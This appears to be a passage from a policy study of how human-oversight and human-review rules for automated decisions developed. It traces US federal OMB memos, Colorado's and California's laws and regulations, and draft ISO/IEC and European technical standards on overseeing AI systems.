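Due process could have led American officials to adopt human review without European influence. It explains appeals better than supervision, because it gives people a chance to contest a decision but doesn't require that an employee be able to stop a machine. The documents show only a modest link between due process and human oversight. In *Guidance on Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use* (2024), a reply to public comments on its draft memo, OMB said that the new practices would supplement existing law, including any notice that due process requires, and that agencies could use the appeal procedures they already had. OMB did not present due process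 as the reason for human oversight.

The Administrative Conference of the United States, which advises the federal government on procedure, had commissioned *Government by Algorithm* (2020) from Engstrom and colleagues. They surveyed 142 federal agencies and other bodies and found that nearly half had used or tried AI. They doubted that having a human in the process would be enough, because officials may defer too much to an algorithm.

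To remedy this, they proposed a test in which an agency would set aside a random sample of cases for employees to decide without the software. If employees who saw a score rejected 30% of disability claims, and employees who didn't see it rejected 20% of similar claims, the agency would know that the score was changing decisions and could investigate which group was right. Neither of the later OMB memos requires this comparison. The 2025 memo comes closest by requiring agencies to assess an AI system's expected benefits against their existing processes.

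### From principles to a binding rule

Executive Order 13960, which Trump signed in December 2020, set out principles for trustworthy AI in government. It required agencies to assign human responsibilities clearly and to maintain ways to "supersede, disengage, or deactivate" AI that didn't perform as intended, but it did not give anyone a right to a human decision. The Defense Department's AI principles, published in February 2020, had already called for the ability to "disengage or deactivate" systems that behave in unintended ways. The civilian order probably took the idea from them.

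The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) repeated the order's three verbs in its voluntary *AI Risk Management Framework* of January 2023. The framework also recommends that organisations define, assess and document their processes for human oversight. An appendix warns that people and AI working together can make more biased decisions than either would alone, though well-designed teams can do better. This warning is closer to the research than anything in the OMB memos. The framework draws on texts from the OECD and the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) mainly for definitions and its account of an AI system's life cycle.

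The duty to let people reach a human comes from a different source, the *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, a set of five non-binding principles that the White House science office published in October 2022. The last principle covers human alternatives, consideration and fallback. The Blueprint supports it with cases such as a patient who was denied pain medication because hospital software had confused her records with her dog's. Such cases show the harm when nobody corrects a mistake, but not how often a reviewer would correct it. The Blueprint also recommends training people to counter automation bias.

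OMB made much of this binding in *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Young, 2024), a memo usually cited as M-24-10. The Blueprint had promised timely human consideration and remedy through a "fallback and escalation process". M-24-10 required "timely human consideration and potential remedy" through a "fallback and escalation system". Both also let people opt out "in favor of a human alternative". The shared wording leaves little doubt that OMB's drafters worked from the Blueprint.

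M-24-10 refers to the Blueprint, the NIST framework and an ISO standard on risk management only as sources of optional extra practices. When some commenters asked OMB to incorporate the OECD principles, OMB pointed them to the same optional list. Others suggested risk tiers like those in the EU's AI Act, but OMB declined and kept its own method, which it described as more streamlined.

One phrase in M-24-10 may still have come from Europe. The memo's duties apply to AI that affects people's rights if its output is a principal basis for a decision with a "legal, material, binding, or similarly significant effect". Article 22 of the GDPR covers decisions with legal or "similarly" significant effects, and several American state privacy laws had already borrowed that language, so OMB could have taken it from either source. The test for which decisions the memo covers would then be partly European,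 though its duties came from American texts.

OMB gave little evidence for the duties. In its reply to commenters, it cited research on flawed training data to defend the memo's data requirements, but it mentioned no research on human reviewers when it explained several changes to the rules on appeals and opt-outs.

### What the 2025 memo kept and cut

Young's successor, Vought, issued the replacement, M-25-21, as *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025). It merged the separate categories for AI that affects rights and AI that affects safety into one called high-impact AI.

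| Clause | M-24-10, March 2024 | M-25-21, April 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Operators learn to interpret and act on the output and to combat problems "such as automation bias" | Operators learn to interpret and act on the output and "manage associated risks" | Kept, without automation bias |
| Oversight | Agencies identify the decisions in which AI may not act without additional human oversight | Agencies ensure oversight "suitable for high-impact use cases" | Reworded; no need to identify decisions |
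| Fail-safe | Required when a person can't practicably intervene at once | Required when practicable and consistent with existing agency practices | Weakened |
| Notice | Agencies tell people when AI leads to a decision against them | No equivalent | Cut |
| Appeal | Timely human consideration where practicable, for AI that affects rights | Timely human review when appropriate, for all high-impact AI | Kept and extended to safety uses |
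| If no appeal is possible | Agencies create another form of human oversight | No equivalent | Cut |
| Opt-out | People can choose a human alternative where practicable | No equivalent, except in some pilots | Cut |
| Waivers | Allowed if compliance would increase overall risk or unacceptably impede critical operations | The same test | Kept word for word |
| Pilots | No general exemption | Exempt if limited in scale and duration and certified by the chief AI officer | Added |

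Suppose an agency refuses someone a loan partly because of an AI system's output. M-24-10 required the agency to tell the applicant that AI had contributed to the refusal and how to contact the agency. M-25-21 still calls for access to human review when appropriate, but it doesn't require the agency to mention the AI. Unless another law requires notice, the applicant may not know there is an AI decision to question.

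M-24-10 defined automation bias and required training to counter it, which was the clearest sign in either memo that anyone had considered how overseers fail. M-25-21 drops both the definition and the reference to automation bias without giving a reason. "Associated risks" could include automation bias, but an agency could also comply without mentioning it to its staff.

M-24-10 treated a fail-safe as the substitute for a person who couldn't intervene in time, and a footnote gave the example of a safety mechanism that must act immediately. M-25-21 repeats the footnote word for word, including the remark that human intervention "would not be practicable in this case", but it drops the sentence that made this connection, so the example loses most of its point.

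Langevin (2026), in *Who Governs Government AI?*, compares the memos and concludes that human oversight remains but opt-outs and specific duties on discrimination are gone. Langevin also describes the new waiver standard as more permissive. The standard's wording is unchanged, so it doesn't support that description, although officials who want faster adoption could apply the same test more generously.

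### The first year of compliance

Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to document the required practices for high-impact AI or stop using it. *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*, an article from the government technology news site FedScoop, reported on the steps 28 agencies had taken. The Department of Veterans Affairs had filled in the compliance fields for all 90 of its high-impact systems in use, and had retired four others or moved them back to an earlier stage. The State Department listed two high-impact systems, neither with information about an appeal process. Five departments, including Justice and Homeland Security, had not published updated inventories or answered FedScoop's questions.

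Waivers were rare. FedScoop found one at the Department of Energy, for a tool that searches documents for lessons learned at Los Alamos National Laboratory. The waiver covered independent review, not human oversight, and the department did not classify the tool as high-impact.

Agencies could avoid the requirements more easily by removing a system's high-impact label, which ends the oversight, training and appeal duties without a waiver. Around the deadline, the Environmental Protection Agency changed a records management system from high-impact to not high-impact, and the Energy Department did the same with two general-purpose Microsoft tools. These changes may well be correct, since a records system isn't obviously used to make decisions about anyone's rights.

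The government-wide figures are harder to interpret. Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) counts 3,611 uses at 56 agencies. According to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*, 12% of them were high-impact, compared with about 16% in the two equivalent categories a year earlier. Some of that drop comes from NASA, which listed 425 uses, only one of them high-impact, after changing how it reported research projects. Without NASA, the 2025 share would be between 13% and 14%.

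Agencies also listed 110 uses in presumed high-impact categories that they had decided were not high-impact, about one for every four they did label high-impact. Many argued that the AI's output was not the "principal basis" for a decision. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden administration's policies, told FedScoop that this can be very hard to establish because such systems usually inform a person who then decides.

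An agency can still argue that the employee's judgement, not the software's output, is the principal basis for a decision. This weakens the memo's rule that adding a reviewer doesn't by itself take an AI use out of the high-impact class. If that argument succeeds, the agency doesn't have to train the employee, provide an appeal or check how well the arrangement works, even if the employee approves whatever the software recommends. British employers similarly assumed that a hiring manager's final click took them outside the rules.

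M-25-21 presumes that AI federal agencies use for pre-employment screening is high-impact if it is a principal basis for a decision. In August 2026 the Office of Personnel Management, which oversees federal hiring, issued a memo on AI use. FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use* (2026) reports that the office considers AI that supports the evaluation of applicants probably not high-impact. Job applicants could therefore lose the right to human review under M-25-21 because a human is already supposed to be involved.

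A separate presidential memo of June 2026 pushes national security agencies to adopt AI faster, according to *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026). It addresses a different area from M-25-21, since both OMB memos exclude national security systems.

### Why the rule survived

Some observers see the continuity as agreement on the merits. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, told FedScoop that it showed wide support for guardrails. Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* (2025) traces the same aims through three administrations. M-25-21's drafters read the old text closely enough to remove notices and opt-outs, so they could have removed oversight too. They also kept the obligation to stop using high-impact AI that doesn't comply, a strong sanction for an administration that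 wanted fewer rules.

But the change of government is a weaker test than it appears, because Trump's own 2020 order began this policy and Vought's memo relies on that order repeatedly. The administration was rejecting Biden's additions more than the idea of supervised AI, which it could regard as its own. The memo also offers no evidence that human oversight works. The administration deleted the one reference to the best-known way overseers fail, which would be odd if it had studied the matter and been persuaded.

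Administrative inertia explains more of the wording. The AI in Government Act of 2020 requires OMB to issue guidance and update it, so officials could not cancel M-24-10 without replacing it. The leftover footnote and the unchanged waiver test show that they produced the replacement by editing the old memo. The two memos are therefore better counted as two editions of one text than as separate judgements by two administrations in favour of human oversight.

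Low cost also explains why many of the oversight rules stayed. An agency that already handles appeals against benefit refusals can extend the same process to decisions made with AI, as both memos allow. An employee was probably already involved in most of its decisions. An opt-out is more expensive because the agency must keep staff to serve everyone who would rather not deal with the software. When the White House (2025) announced the new policy, the federal chief information officer blamed slow adoption of AI largely on "unnecessary bureaucracy". A vague duty to provide suitable oversight is easy to reconcile with that complaint.

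Difficulty of compliance can't fully explain the cuts, since M-25-21 kept testing and impact assessments, which take substantial work. Some cuts, such as those to the duties on discrimination, also fit the administration's opposition to diversity and equity programmes. Still, inertia and ease of compliance together are a better explanation for the oversight clause's survival than a new review of the evidence.

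Human oversight may not stay inexpensive for agencies. In October 2026 Rudolf Rojas, an IT security official at the Department of Agriculture, called keeping a human in the loop "untenable" because the government no longer had the resources. *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts* (Will, 2026) reports that Rojas wanted AI agents to do the work and report back, with minimal privileges and continuous monitoring of networks. Ajay Phogat, an adviser at Customs and Border Protection, disagreed and favoured keeping humans involved. Both were talking largely about security and IT work, where the oversight clause will often not apply. But if staff cuts reach the offices that decide on benefits and loans, agencies will have to pay for oversight that existing employees used to provide at no extra cost. OMB's response will then be better evidence of its commitment to the rule than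 the 2025 memo was.

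## Human review in Colorado and California

Unlike the federal memos, rules in Colorado and California bind private employers, lenders and landlords, and companies must comply with both states' rules from 1 January 2027. Colorado is the more revealing case because its legislature passed a broad AI law in 2024, repealed it before it took effect, and kept human review in a much narrower replacement.

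### What Colorado dropped and kept

Colorado became the first US state with a comprehensive AI law on 17 May 2024 (Boudjalis, *Colorado Moves to Overhaul its AI Act*). The law, SB 24-205, covered "high-risk" systems that were a substantial factor in decisions about matters such as jobs, loans and housing. According to the law blog Byte Back (2026), it required the companies that developed these systems and the deployers that used them to take reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination. Deployers also had to run a risk management programme and complete impact assessments. Anyone who received an adverse decision could appeal, and the appeal had to allow for human review "if technically feasible".

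Governor Jared Polis signed the 2024 Act with reservations and asked legislators to improve it. They postponed its start date from February to June 2026. On 14 May 2026, weeks before the Act was due to start, Polis signed a replacement, SB 26-189 (Morrison Foerster, 2026). The 2024 Act therefore never applied to any decision, and legislators had no results from it to learn from when they rewrote it.

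According to another law firm, Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), the main structural change is that duties to inform the public have replaced the duties of care, risk assessments and notices to the attorney general. Suppose a landlord's software gives an applicant a low score and the landlord refuses the tenancy. The 2024 Act would have required the landlord to assess in advance whether the software might discriminate. The new law instead requires the landlord to tell people that it uses the software, explain within 30 days of a refusal what part the software played, and let the applicant correct wrong data and ask for a human review.

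This relies much more on individual complaints. A review helps only the applicants who ask for one, whereas an assessment might have found a fault that affected all of them. Discrimination law still applies to the landlord, but someone has to bring a case.

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) defines meaningful human review in some detail. The reviewer must have the authority to approve, modify or override the decision, and must also:

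- consider relevant primary evidence that is available;
- have training in how to conduct the review;
- not "default to the system output";
- have enough information to understand the output's intended use, its limitations, the kinds of data behind it and the main factors that produced it.

The condition about not defaulting to the output is the closest the act comes to mentioning automation bias. Like the EU's clause on automation bias, this condition would be hard to enforce in a single case.

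The right to a review applies only "to the extent commercially reasonable", which lets companies argue that a review would cost too much. The 2024 limit was technical feasibility, which would have excused few companies because they can nearly always find a way for a person to look at a file.

The act also has large exemptions. It treats insurers as compliant if they are subject to Colorado's separate insurance rules on algorithms, and most of it does not apply to health providers and health plans covered by federal privacy law, except when they make employment decisions. Schools can use their existing appeal procedures. Only the attorney general can enforce the act, and must usually give a company 60 days to correct a fixable violation. The legislature gave the Department of Law $46,190 for the first year, assuming the work would take 0.4 of a full-time employee.

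### California's choice between an opt-out and an appeal

California's rules are regulations under its consumer privacy law. Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, finds that they cover fewer systems than Colorado's act but give people more rights.

| | Colorado's 2024 Act (repealed) | Colorado's SB 26-189 | California's regulations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Systems covered | AI that is a substantial factor in an important decision | Technology whose output is more than a minimal factor and affects the outcome | Technology that makes an important decision without human involvement |
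| If a person makes the decision | The law can still apply | The law can still apply | The rules don't apply if the person can interpret the output, analyses it with other relevant information and can change the decision |
| Assessment in advance | Impact assessment | None | Risk assessment |
| Opt-out from automation | No new right | No new right | Yes, unless the business offers a human appeal or another exception applies |
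| Human review afterwards | On appeal, if technically feasible | On request, to the extent commercially reasonable | Required only if the business relies on it to avoid offering an opt-out |
| Size of business | Any, with lighter duties for some small ones | Any, including nonprofits | Only above thresholds, such as about $28 million in annual revenue |

California's rules resemble Article 22 of the GDPR in how human involvement affects what they cover, and Colorado's resemble the federal memo M-25-21 in the same respect.

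A California business that automates a decision can either let people opt out and use another process for them, or offer an appeal to a human who can overturn the result. Suppose a lender receives 10,000 applications and 800 people opt out. Its staff must decide those 800 cases some other way. If the lender offers appeals instead, the software decides all 10,000 and staff review only the refusals that applicants contest, perhaps 100. Appeals are cheaper for the lender and focus human effort on disputed decisions.

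In some cases a business does not have to offer either. One exception covers technology used only to assess a person's ability to perform when making a hiring or admission decision, if the technology works for that purpose and does not unlawfully discriminate.

The California agency's first draft centred on the opt-out, as Bloomberg Law reported in *California Draft Rules for AI Decisions Let Consumers Opt Out* (2023). The agency narrowed its rules in 2025 after objections from businesses, legislators and Governor Gavin Newsom. The White House budget office made a similar choice that year, removing the opt-out from its rules for federal agencies but keeping the appeal. In both places, people who wanted fewer burdens could accept human review of complaints more easily than a right to avoid the software.

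### Shared wording

Colorado's new act and California's regulations share unusual wording in their definitions. Both cover technology that processes personal data (or "information", in California) and "uses computation". An earlier California draft, as the National Law Review paraphrases it, covered systems that use computations to make decisions or to "facilitate human decision-making". California later limited its definition to technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. Colorado's act is closer to the abandoned draft because it covers output used to "make, guide, or assist" a decision.

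The lists of excluded tools are even more alike. Colorado exempts 14 ordinary technologies, including calculators, firewalls, web caching, spell-checking and "spam- and robocall-filtering". California's regulations exclude the same tools in a different order. Two sets of drafters are unlikely to have thought of robocall filtering and web caching independently, so the lists are probably linked. It is unclear who wrote the list first, because Colorado's 2024 Act already had a longer list that included these tools, and California's drafts from that spring had a similar one.

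Colorado's laws also contain European wording, though the newer one has less of it. The 2024 Act applied to decisions with a "material legal or similarly significant effect", a version of the GDPR's phrase that Colorado had already used in its 2021 privacy law. It also shared the terms "high-risk" and "deployer" with the EU's AI Act, and its definition of an AI system closely followed the OECD's. SB 26-189 keeps "deployer" and drops the rest.

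Before either AI law, Colorado had already adopted the idea that human involvement must be meaningful. Regulations under the state's privacy law, in force since 2023, distinguish a person who gives the data or output "meaningful consideration" and can change the result from one who merely looks at it. European data protection authorities had made much the same distinction in 2018. Colorado's drafters in 2026 could therefore have taken the European test from their state's rules without consulting a European text.

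Other parts of the act come from American credit law. Since the 1970s, federal law has required lenders to notify people who are refused credit and to give the reasons, at least on request. SB 26-189 extends this approach to other fields and lets lenders meet its disclosure duties through their existing federal notices if those contain the required information. Credit law is a less likely source for the act's human review than for its notices, since it doesn't generally entitle a refused borrower to have a person reconsider the application.

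### How the text travelled

The 2024 Act grew partly out of a working group of state legislators led by James Maroney, a Connecticut senator, and supported by the Future of Privacy Forum, a policy group. Robert Rodriguez, the Colorado senator who sponsored the 2024 Act, took part. Maroney's own bill had much the same structure and wording as Colorado's. The Connecticut Senate passed it in 2024, but the governor threatened a veto and the House never voted on it.

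Other states considered this approach and rejected it. Virginia's legislature passed a related bill in 2025, but Governor Glenn Youngkin vetoed it. Texas removed most of the duties for private companies from a broad bill before passing it. A count of states with comprehensive AI laws would leave out these decisions. They are weak evidence of states' views on human review, however, because opponents objected mainly to the cost and breadth of the bills as a whole.

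SB 26-189 instead came through a working group that Polis convened in Colorado. The title of the group's March 2026 draft, *Concerning the Use of Automated Decision Making Technology in Consequential Decisions* (AI Policy Working Group, 2026), begins with nearly the same words as the later bill's title, and Boudjalis lists human review among the draft's main elements. Rodriguez sponsored the new bill as well. The overlap in people helps explain why human review carried over, but the group also had a practical reason to start from the existing statute, because its task was to replace that statute.

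### Does EU market power explain the similarity?

The legal scholar Anu Bradford uses the term Brussels Effect for the EU's power to set rules far beyond its borders. Companies must meet the EU's strict standards to sell in its large market, and they apply those standards worldwide if that costs less than running two versions of a product. Once they have paid to comply, they may also want the same standards at home, which makes the Brussels Effect a form of competition.

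The best evidence for a Brussels Effect in Colorado is the vocabulary that the 2024 Act shares with the EU's AI Act. The Colorado Department of Law's *Pre-Rulemaking Considerations* (2026) also lists harmony with "other state, national, and international frameworks" among its aims. But Colorado's legislators could have taken the vocabulary from the EU law, or from a common source such as the OECD, without any pressure from the European market.

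The timing counts against the market explanation. The EU had not yet given the AI Act final approval when Polis signed Colorado's first law, and the Act's high-risk duties for uses such as hiring do not apply until December 2027. Companies had therefore barely begun to pay the compliance costs that are supposed to make them support the same rule at home.

American businesses did not ask for European rules either. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, written for the US Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026) complained that Colorado's draft regulations diverged from comparable "federal and state frameworks". The Future of Privacy Forum, according to its summary of its comments, also wanted the regulations to work with existing state and federal privacy law. If compliance with European rules were driving their preferences, we would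 expect at least some requests to match the EU.

Colorado also moved away from the EU's approach when its legislature removed the parts of its 2024 Act that most resembled the EU's AI Act, including the high-risk category and the assessments. It kept human review on request, which Article 14 of the AI Act does not provide. Article 22 of the GDPR does provide it, but as a safeguard for exceptions to a prohibition that Colorado never adopted.

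Bradford's mechanism also poorly explains the spread of human review, because a company can easily limit review to one place. A bank can hire reviewers for its German customers without offering them in Denver. The argument would be stronger for the design duties in Article 14, since a software company may well prefer to build one interface for every market. European ideas clearly influenced the American texts, but the evidence fits borrowing by drafters much better than pressure from the EU's market.

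### Evidence that review works, or a clause that opponents could accept

In 2026, the Colorado legislature had little time to examine the research on human reviewers. FastDemocracy's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026) shows that the House voted on SB 26-189 on 9 May, eight days after its introduction. An early summary of the bill by the Colorado General Assembly already included human review, so the real decision to keep it came earlier, during the negotiations.

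*Colorado Act Legislation*, by the law firm Taft, describes several years of bargaining between people who wanted more consumer protection and those who feared the costs to business. According to the law firm Lathrop GPM, business critics had focused on the broad risk management duties and the impact assessments. Those requirements were dropped, and human review survived with a limit based on cost. We would expect this result if the negotiators kept the protections that opponents could tolerate.

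The definition of meaningful review suggests that evidence had some influence. The 2024 Act did not define human review, while SB 26-189 guards against reviewers who lack authority, training or information, or who just accept the software's answer. Someone involved evidently knew how human review fails, but they could have learned it from research, or from Colorado's privacy regulations and the long legal argument over token reviewers. In either case, the definition describes a good review and doesn't show that reviewers who meet it correct many mistakes.

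The order of events also suggests that evidence was not decisive. In June 2026, a month after Polis signed the act that made human review compulsory, the Colorado Department of Law asked the public whether "empirical research or other evidence" supported the need for specific regulations, and what risks or benefits greater human involvement might bring. In August, the department explained its draft in *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Act Proposed Rules* (2026) but cited no research on reviewers.

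Neither the act nor the department's official reasons contain a finding that human review works, and compromise is the better-supported explanation for why the clause survived. Witnesses or members of the working group may still have discussed research on its effectiveness, and a legislator could reasonably support human review for fairness alone.

### The attorney general's regulations

The legislature left Attorney General Phil Weiser to work out what a meaningful review requires. In its August draft, the Colorado Department of Law (2026) proposed that, where feasible, the reviewer should not be the person who made the original decision or anyone who works under that person. Managers could not steer the reviewer or retaliate, and the review could not use automated decision-making technology. A company that considered a review commercially unreasonable would have to prove it with specific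 evidence. If the decision severely and irreversibly denied someone a basic need such as housing, the department would presume that a review was reasonable.

These proposals address known causes of weak review, and they go much further than the one sentence on staffing in the EU's AI Act. Yet one of the draft's examples shows how limited a review could still be. A shop's software refuses a customer a credit card because of a low credit score. The reviewer confirms that the software worked as intended and that the score was below the threshold, but does not have to look at the underlying evidence. Such a review checks the software more than it reconsiders the customer's case, and it is in tension with the act's requirement that reviewers consider available primary evidence.

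Businesses objected to the short time to comply and the detail of the rules. AFSA (2026), a trade association for consumer lenders, wrote that companies could not responsibly build a human review function "in a matter of weeks" and asked for nine to twelve months. The Chamber considered the reviewer standards stricter than the statute. The privacy group EPIC and two consumer organisations instead urged the department to strengthen the regulations.

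The sharpest dispute was over when the act applies. Under the October draft, the state would presume that software had influenced a decision if the decision-maker had reviewed the software's output and the final decision was consistent with it. The Chamber argued that this confuses correlation with causation, which is partly right. If software and a recruiter each judge 90% of candidates correctly, and their errors are unrelated, they will agree on 82% of candidates even if the recruiter never sees the score. But only the employer can record how the recruiter decided, which is a reason to make the employer produce the evidence.

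Weiser adopted the regulations on 19 November and kept a presumption of this kind. Staney (2026), in *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof*, quotes an example in which a hiring manager reads work samples, interviews every candidate and also sees an AI score. The state presumes that the score mattered. The manager can probably rebut this with evidence of the review, including proof that they had enough time and the authority to disagree, but a manager who just takes the top name on a ranked list cannot. British employers who relied on a manager's final click would have had a much harder time under this test.

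The adopted regulations also require a company to confirm a request for human review within 10 days and complete the review within 45. They still bar AI from assisting with the review. The regulations were not yet final as of 3 December, according to Staney.

### The lawsuit by xAI

Elon Musk's AI company xAI sued in April 2026 to stop Colorado's 2024 Act, and the federal government joined the case on xAI's side. In December 2025, President Trump had issued an executive order telling the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws. The order criticised Colorado's ban on algorithmic discrimination on the ground that it might force AI models to produce false results. That objection has little to do with human review, and SB 26-189 has since removed the duty of care it targeted.

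The case continues nonetheless. *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (Mills, 2026) reported in October that enforcement was suspended, and Staney adds that the suspension lasts until two weeks after the judge rules. xAI challenged a law that no longer exists, so the parties may still dispute how far the order protects companies from the new one. Colorado companies will have to give people a human review from 1 January, but the attorney general may not yet be able to act against a company that refuses.

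## International and European technical standards

Colorado's attorney general wrote regulations to specify what a human review involves. For Article 14 of the AI Act, much of that detail is left to technical standards, documents in which experts set out how to build, test or manage something. For example, Article 14 requires that an overseer be able to halt a system, but it sets no time limit for stopping it. Two draft standards on human oversight, the international ISO/IEC 42105 and the European prEN 18229-3, are well advanced. Engineers had studied how people supervise machines for decades before the AI Act, so their standards could have reached the same rule independently.

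### How committees make a standard

Most countries have a national standards body, such as DIN in Germany, BSI in Britain and ANSI in the United States. These bodies are the members of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), which writes AI standards with the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) through a joint committee, SC 42. According to ISO's page on the committee, it was created in 2017 and ANSI is its secretariat.

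National bodies send experts to a working group, which writes the text. A committee draft then circulates within the technical committee for study (ISO, 2026). Once the committee reaches consensus, the text becomes a draft international standard, and at least 75% of the national bodies that vote must approve it. A final draft then needs the same majority in a confirmation vote.

These votes measure how widely national bodies accept a text. A body may approve a standard because research persuaded its experts or because its country's companies already work that way, so a standard can pass without any study of whether its advice works.

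European standards come from two linked organisations, CEN and CENELEC, whose joint committee on AI is called JTC 21. A working group drafts the text, and national bodies collect public comments during a stage called the enquiry. A formal vote normally follows, and the drafters must submit a table of the comments for it, according to CEN's *Preparation and Submission of files*.

National bodies then publish the European text under their own labels. DIN EN 18229-3 in Germany and BS EN 18229-3 in Britain are the same document, and ISS's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) registers a Serbian version too. The number of countries with a standard on human oversight will therefore be a poor measure of how many studied the subject.

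### What changes when the EU cites a standard

Standards are usually voluntary for companies, and they remain so under the AI Act. But the Commission can ask CEN and CENELEC to write a standard in support of a law and, if it accepts the result, publish a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. Authorities then presume that a product that follows the standard meets the legal requirements the standard covers. StandICT.eu's *Improving the trustworthiness of AI systems with a harmonized standard* describes this presumption of conformity as one way for companies to prove that they conform with the Act.

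Suppose a company sells software that ranks job applicants. Without a standard, it has to argue that its customers' staff can oversee the software "effectively", and two authorities might disagree. With a cited standard, it can document how the product meets each clause, and an authority that still objects must explain why the presumption should not hold. Companies may use a different method, but they then have to make their own case. Most will probably prefer the standard, so its clauses could determine what human oversight means in many products. The lack of finished standards was also one of the Commission's reasons for delaying Article 14.

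The presumption of conformity applies only to the legal requirements that the standard covers. An annex, usually called Annex ZA, shows which clauses of the standard correspond to which articles of the law. CENELEC's *Drafting EN IEC standards for citation in the OJEU* allows a standard's scope to be broader than the law behind it, so a committee can add content of its own. But before the formal vote on such a standard, CEN requires drafters to account for comments from specialist assessors, who check whether the text fits the Commission's request and the law.

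A standardisation request limits what a committee can conclude. The European Commission's *Draft Standardisation Request* (2022) already listed human oversight among the legal requirements that the new standards would support, although the AI Act was still a proposal. The purpose was to "prepare the necessary technical ground" for the Act. A committee working under such a request can decide how overseers should intervene, but it can't sensibly reply that overseers rarely catch mistakes and that the EU should drop the requirement.

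### Two drafts on human oversight

The two texts have different legal roles and are at different stages.

| | ISO/IEC 42105 | prEN 18229-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Content | Guidance | Terminology, concepts, requirements and guidance |
| Intended users | Organisations of all types | Mainly organisations that place AI systems on the market or put them into service |
| Drafting group | SC 42, working group on trustworthiness | JTC 21, working group on foundational and societal aspects |
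| German comment period | Ended 16 February 2026 | 7 August to 7 October 2026 |
| Latest recorded stage | Final draft, not yet published in July 2026 | Draft for public comment |

The international project, ISO/IEC's *Guidance for human oversight of AI systems* (2025), is the older of the two. It began in August 2023, and a ballot on the committee draft opened in December 2024. Voting on the draft international standard started on 24 November 2025. By June 2026, ISO's work list showed it as a final draft. ISO's July bulletin does not list it among the final drafts sent out for a vote or among the standards published that month.

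ISO/IEC 42105 defines human oversight as "human control and monitoring of AI systems", and ISO/IEC intends the standard to apply throughout a system's life cycle. A company that follows it gains no presumption of conformity with the AI Act, because that presumption requires a European standard cited in the Official Journal.

The international draft extends ISO/IEC's *Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems* (TS 8200), a 34-page specification published in April 2024. It covers whether an outside controller can observe a system's state, how the system moves from one state to another, how control passes between the controller and the system, and what that transfer requires. If a passenger in a driverless car travelling at 30 metres a second needs six seconds to understand a warning and take the wheel, the car covers 180 metres before the passenger has control. The designer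 has to make the car warn earlier or slow down by itself.

The European draft once covered human oversight together with logging and transparency, according to ISS (2025). By March 2026 oversight had moved to a separate Part 3, still combined with transparency, and by the summer it had its own part. DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) gives 29 May 2026 as the start of the German project, but the content is older. VDE, a German association of electrical engineers, had described the earlier combined text as covering risk management, measures carried out by deployers, and biometric identification, all of which reappear in the 2026 draft.

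The enquiry had only just ended in October, so the text can still change, and no company can yet use it to claim a presumption of conformity.

### How closely the European draft follows Article 14

DIN publishes the draft's table of contents free of charge. The headings match Article 14 closely.

| Article 14 of the AI Act | Headings in prEN 18229-3 |
|---|---|
| Oversight measures that the provider leaves to the customer | Deployer-implemented measures, with limitations on residual risk |
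| Awareness of automation bias | Awareness of automation bias; testing for automation bias |
| Correct interpretation of the output | Output interpretation support; training material |
| Power to disregard, override or reverse the output | Disregard; override; reverse |
| Power to halt the system in a safe state | Safe state transition |
| Separate checks by two people for remote biometric identification | Review process; reviewer independence; reviewer competency |
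| No explicit counterpart | Reaction timeframe; overload and conflict; technical infeasibility of real-time human intervention |

The draft standard lists "disregard", "override" and "reverse" in the same order as the Act, as we'd expect given that its Annex ZA links it to the Act. The standard is therefore not independent support for Article 14's list of abilities.

The headings in the last row cover two problems that Article 14 does not mention. A person who must respond within two seconds needs a different arrangement from one who has two days, and someone watching eleven screens may miss an alert on one of them. The draft also divides oversight into retrospective review, intervention after an alert, and continuous monitoring, which make different demands on people's attention. A lender could have staff check last month's refusals, review applications the software flags as unusual, or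 watch all the results as they appear.

The headings show that the drafters considered these problems, but not how good their solutions are. The two clauses on automation bias take up less than a page, since both fall on page 21 and the next clause starts there too. The clauses on remote biometric identification run from page 24 to page 26. The drafters may have had little to say about a bias that can affect every kind of system, or they may deal with it elsewhere, under headings such as overload.

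### The people behind both drafts

The same German committee, a DIN group on trustworthiness, is responsible for both the European draft and the ISO/IEC draft. DIN names the committee on the page for the European draft, and the page for the ISO/IEC draft gives the same committee number. In Britain, BSI's *Guidance for human oversight of AI systems* (2025) and *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) both list the committee ART/1.

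The German overlap is more informative because that group specialises in trustworthiness. ART/1 is Britain's general AI committee, so it would probably handle both drafts whatever they contained. A shared national committee also doesn't prove that the same people wrote both texts, since the international and European working groups are separate. At least three experts are connected with CEN-CENELEC's draft: Patrick Bezombes and Enrico Panai from France, both listed as convenors, and Eva Marečková from the Czech Republic. Their involvement doesn't establish who worked on ISO/IEC 42105.

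Still, the overlap makes it easy for ideas to pass from one draft to the other. British experts can comment on a standard written for an EU law that doesn't bind Britain, and BSI lists its version of ISO/IEC 42105 as identical to the international one. If both standards are published, the same people will be partly responsible for any similar wording in the British and European versions.

Institutions that wrote the policy texts also have formal links to SC 42. Twenty-nine outside organisations, including the European Commission and the OECD, have liaison status, which lets them follow and contribute to the committee's work without a vote. The European Parliament has a liaison at working-group level. Article 14's ideas could plausibly reach the committee through these links, although liaison status doesn't show that an organisation changed the text.

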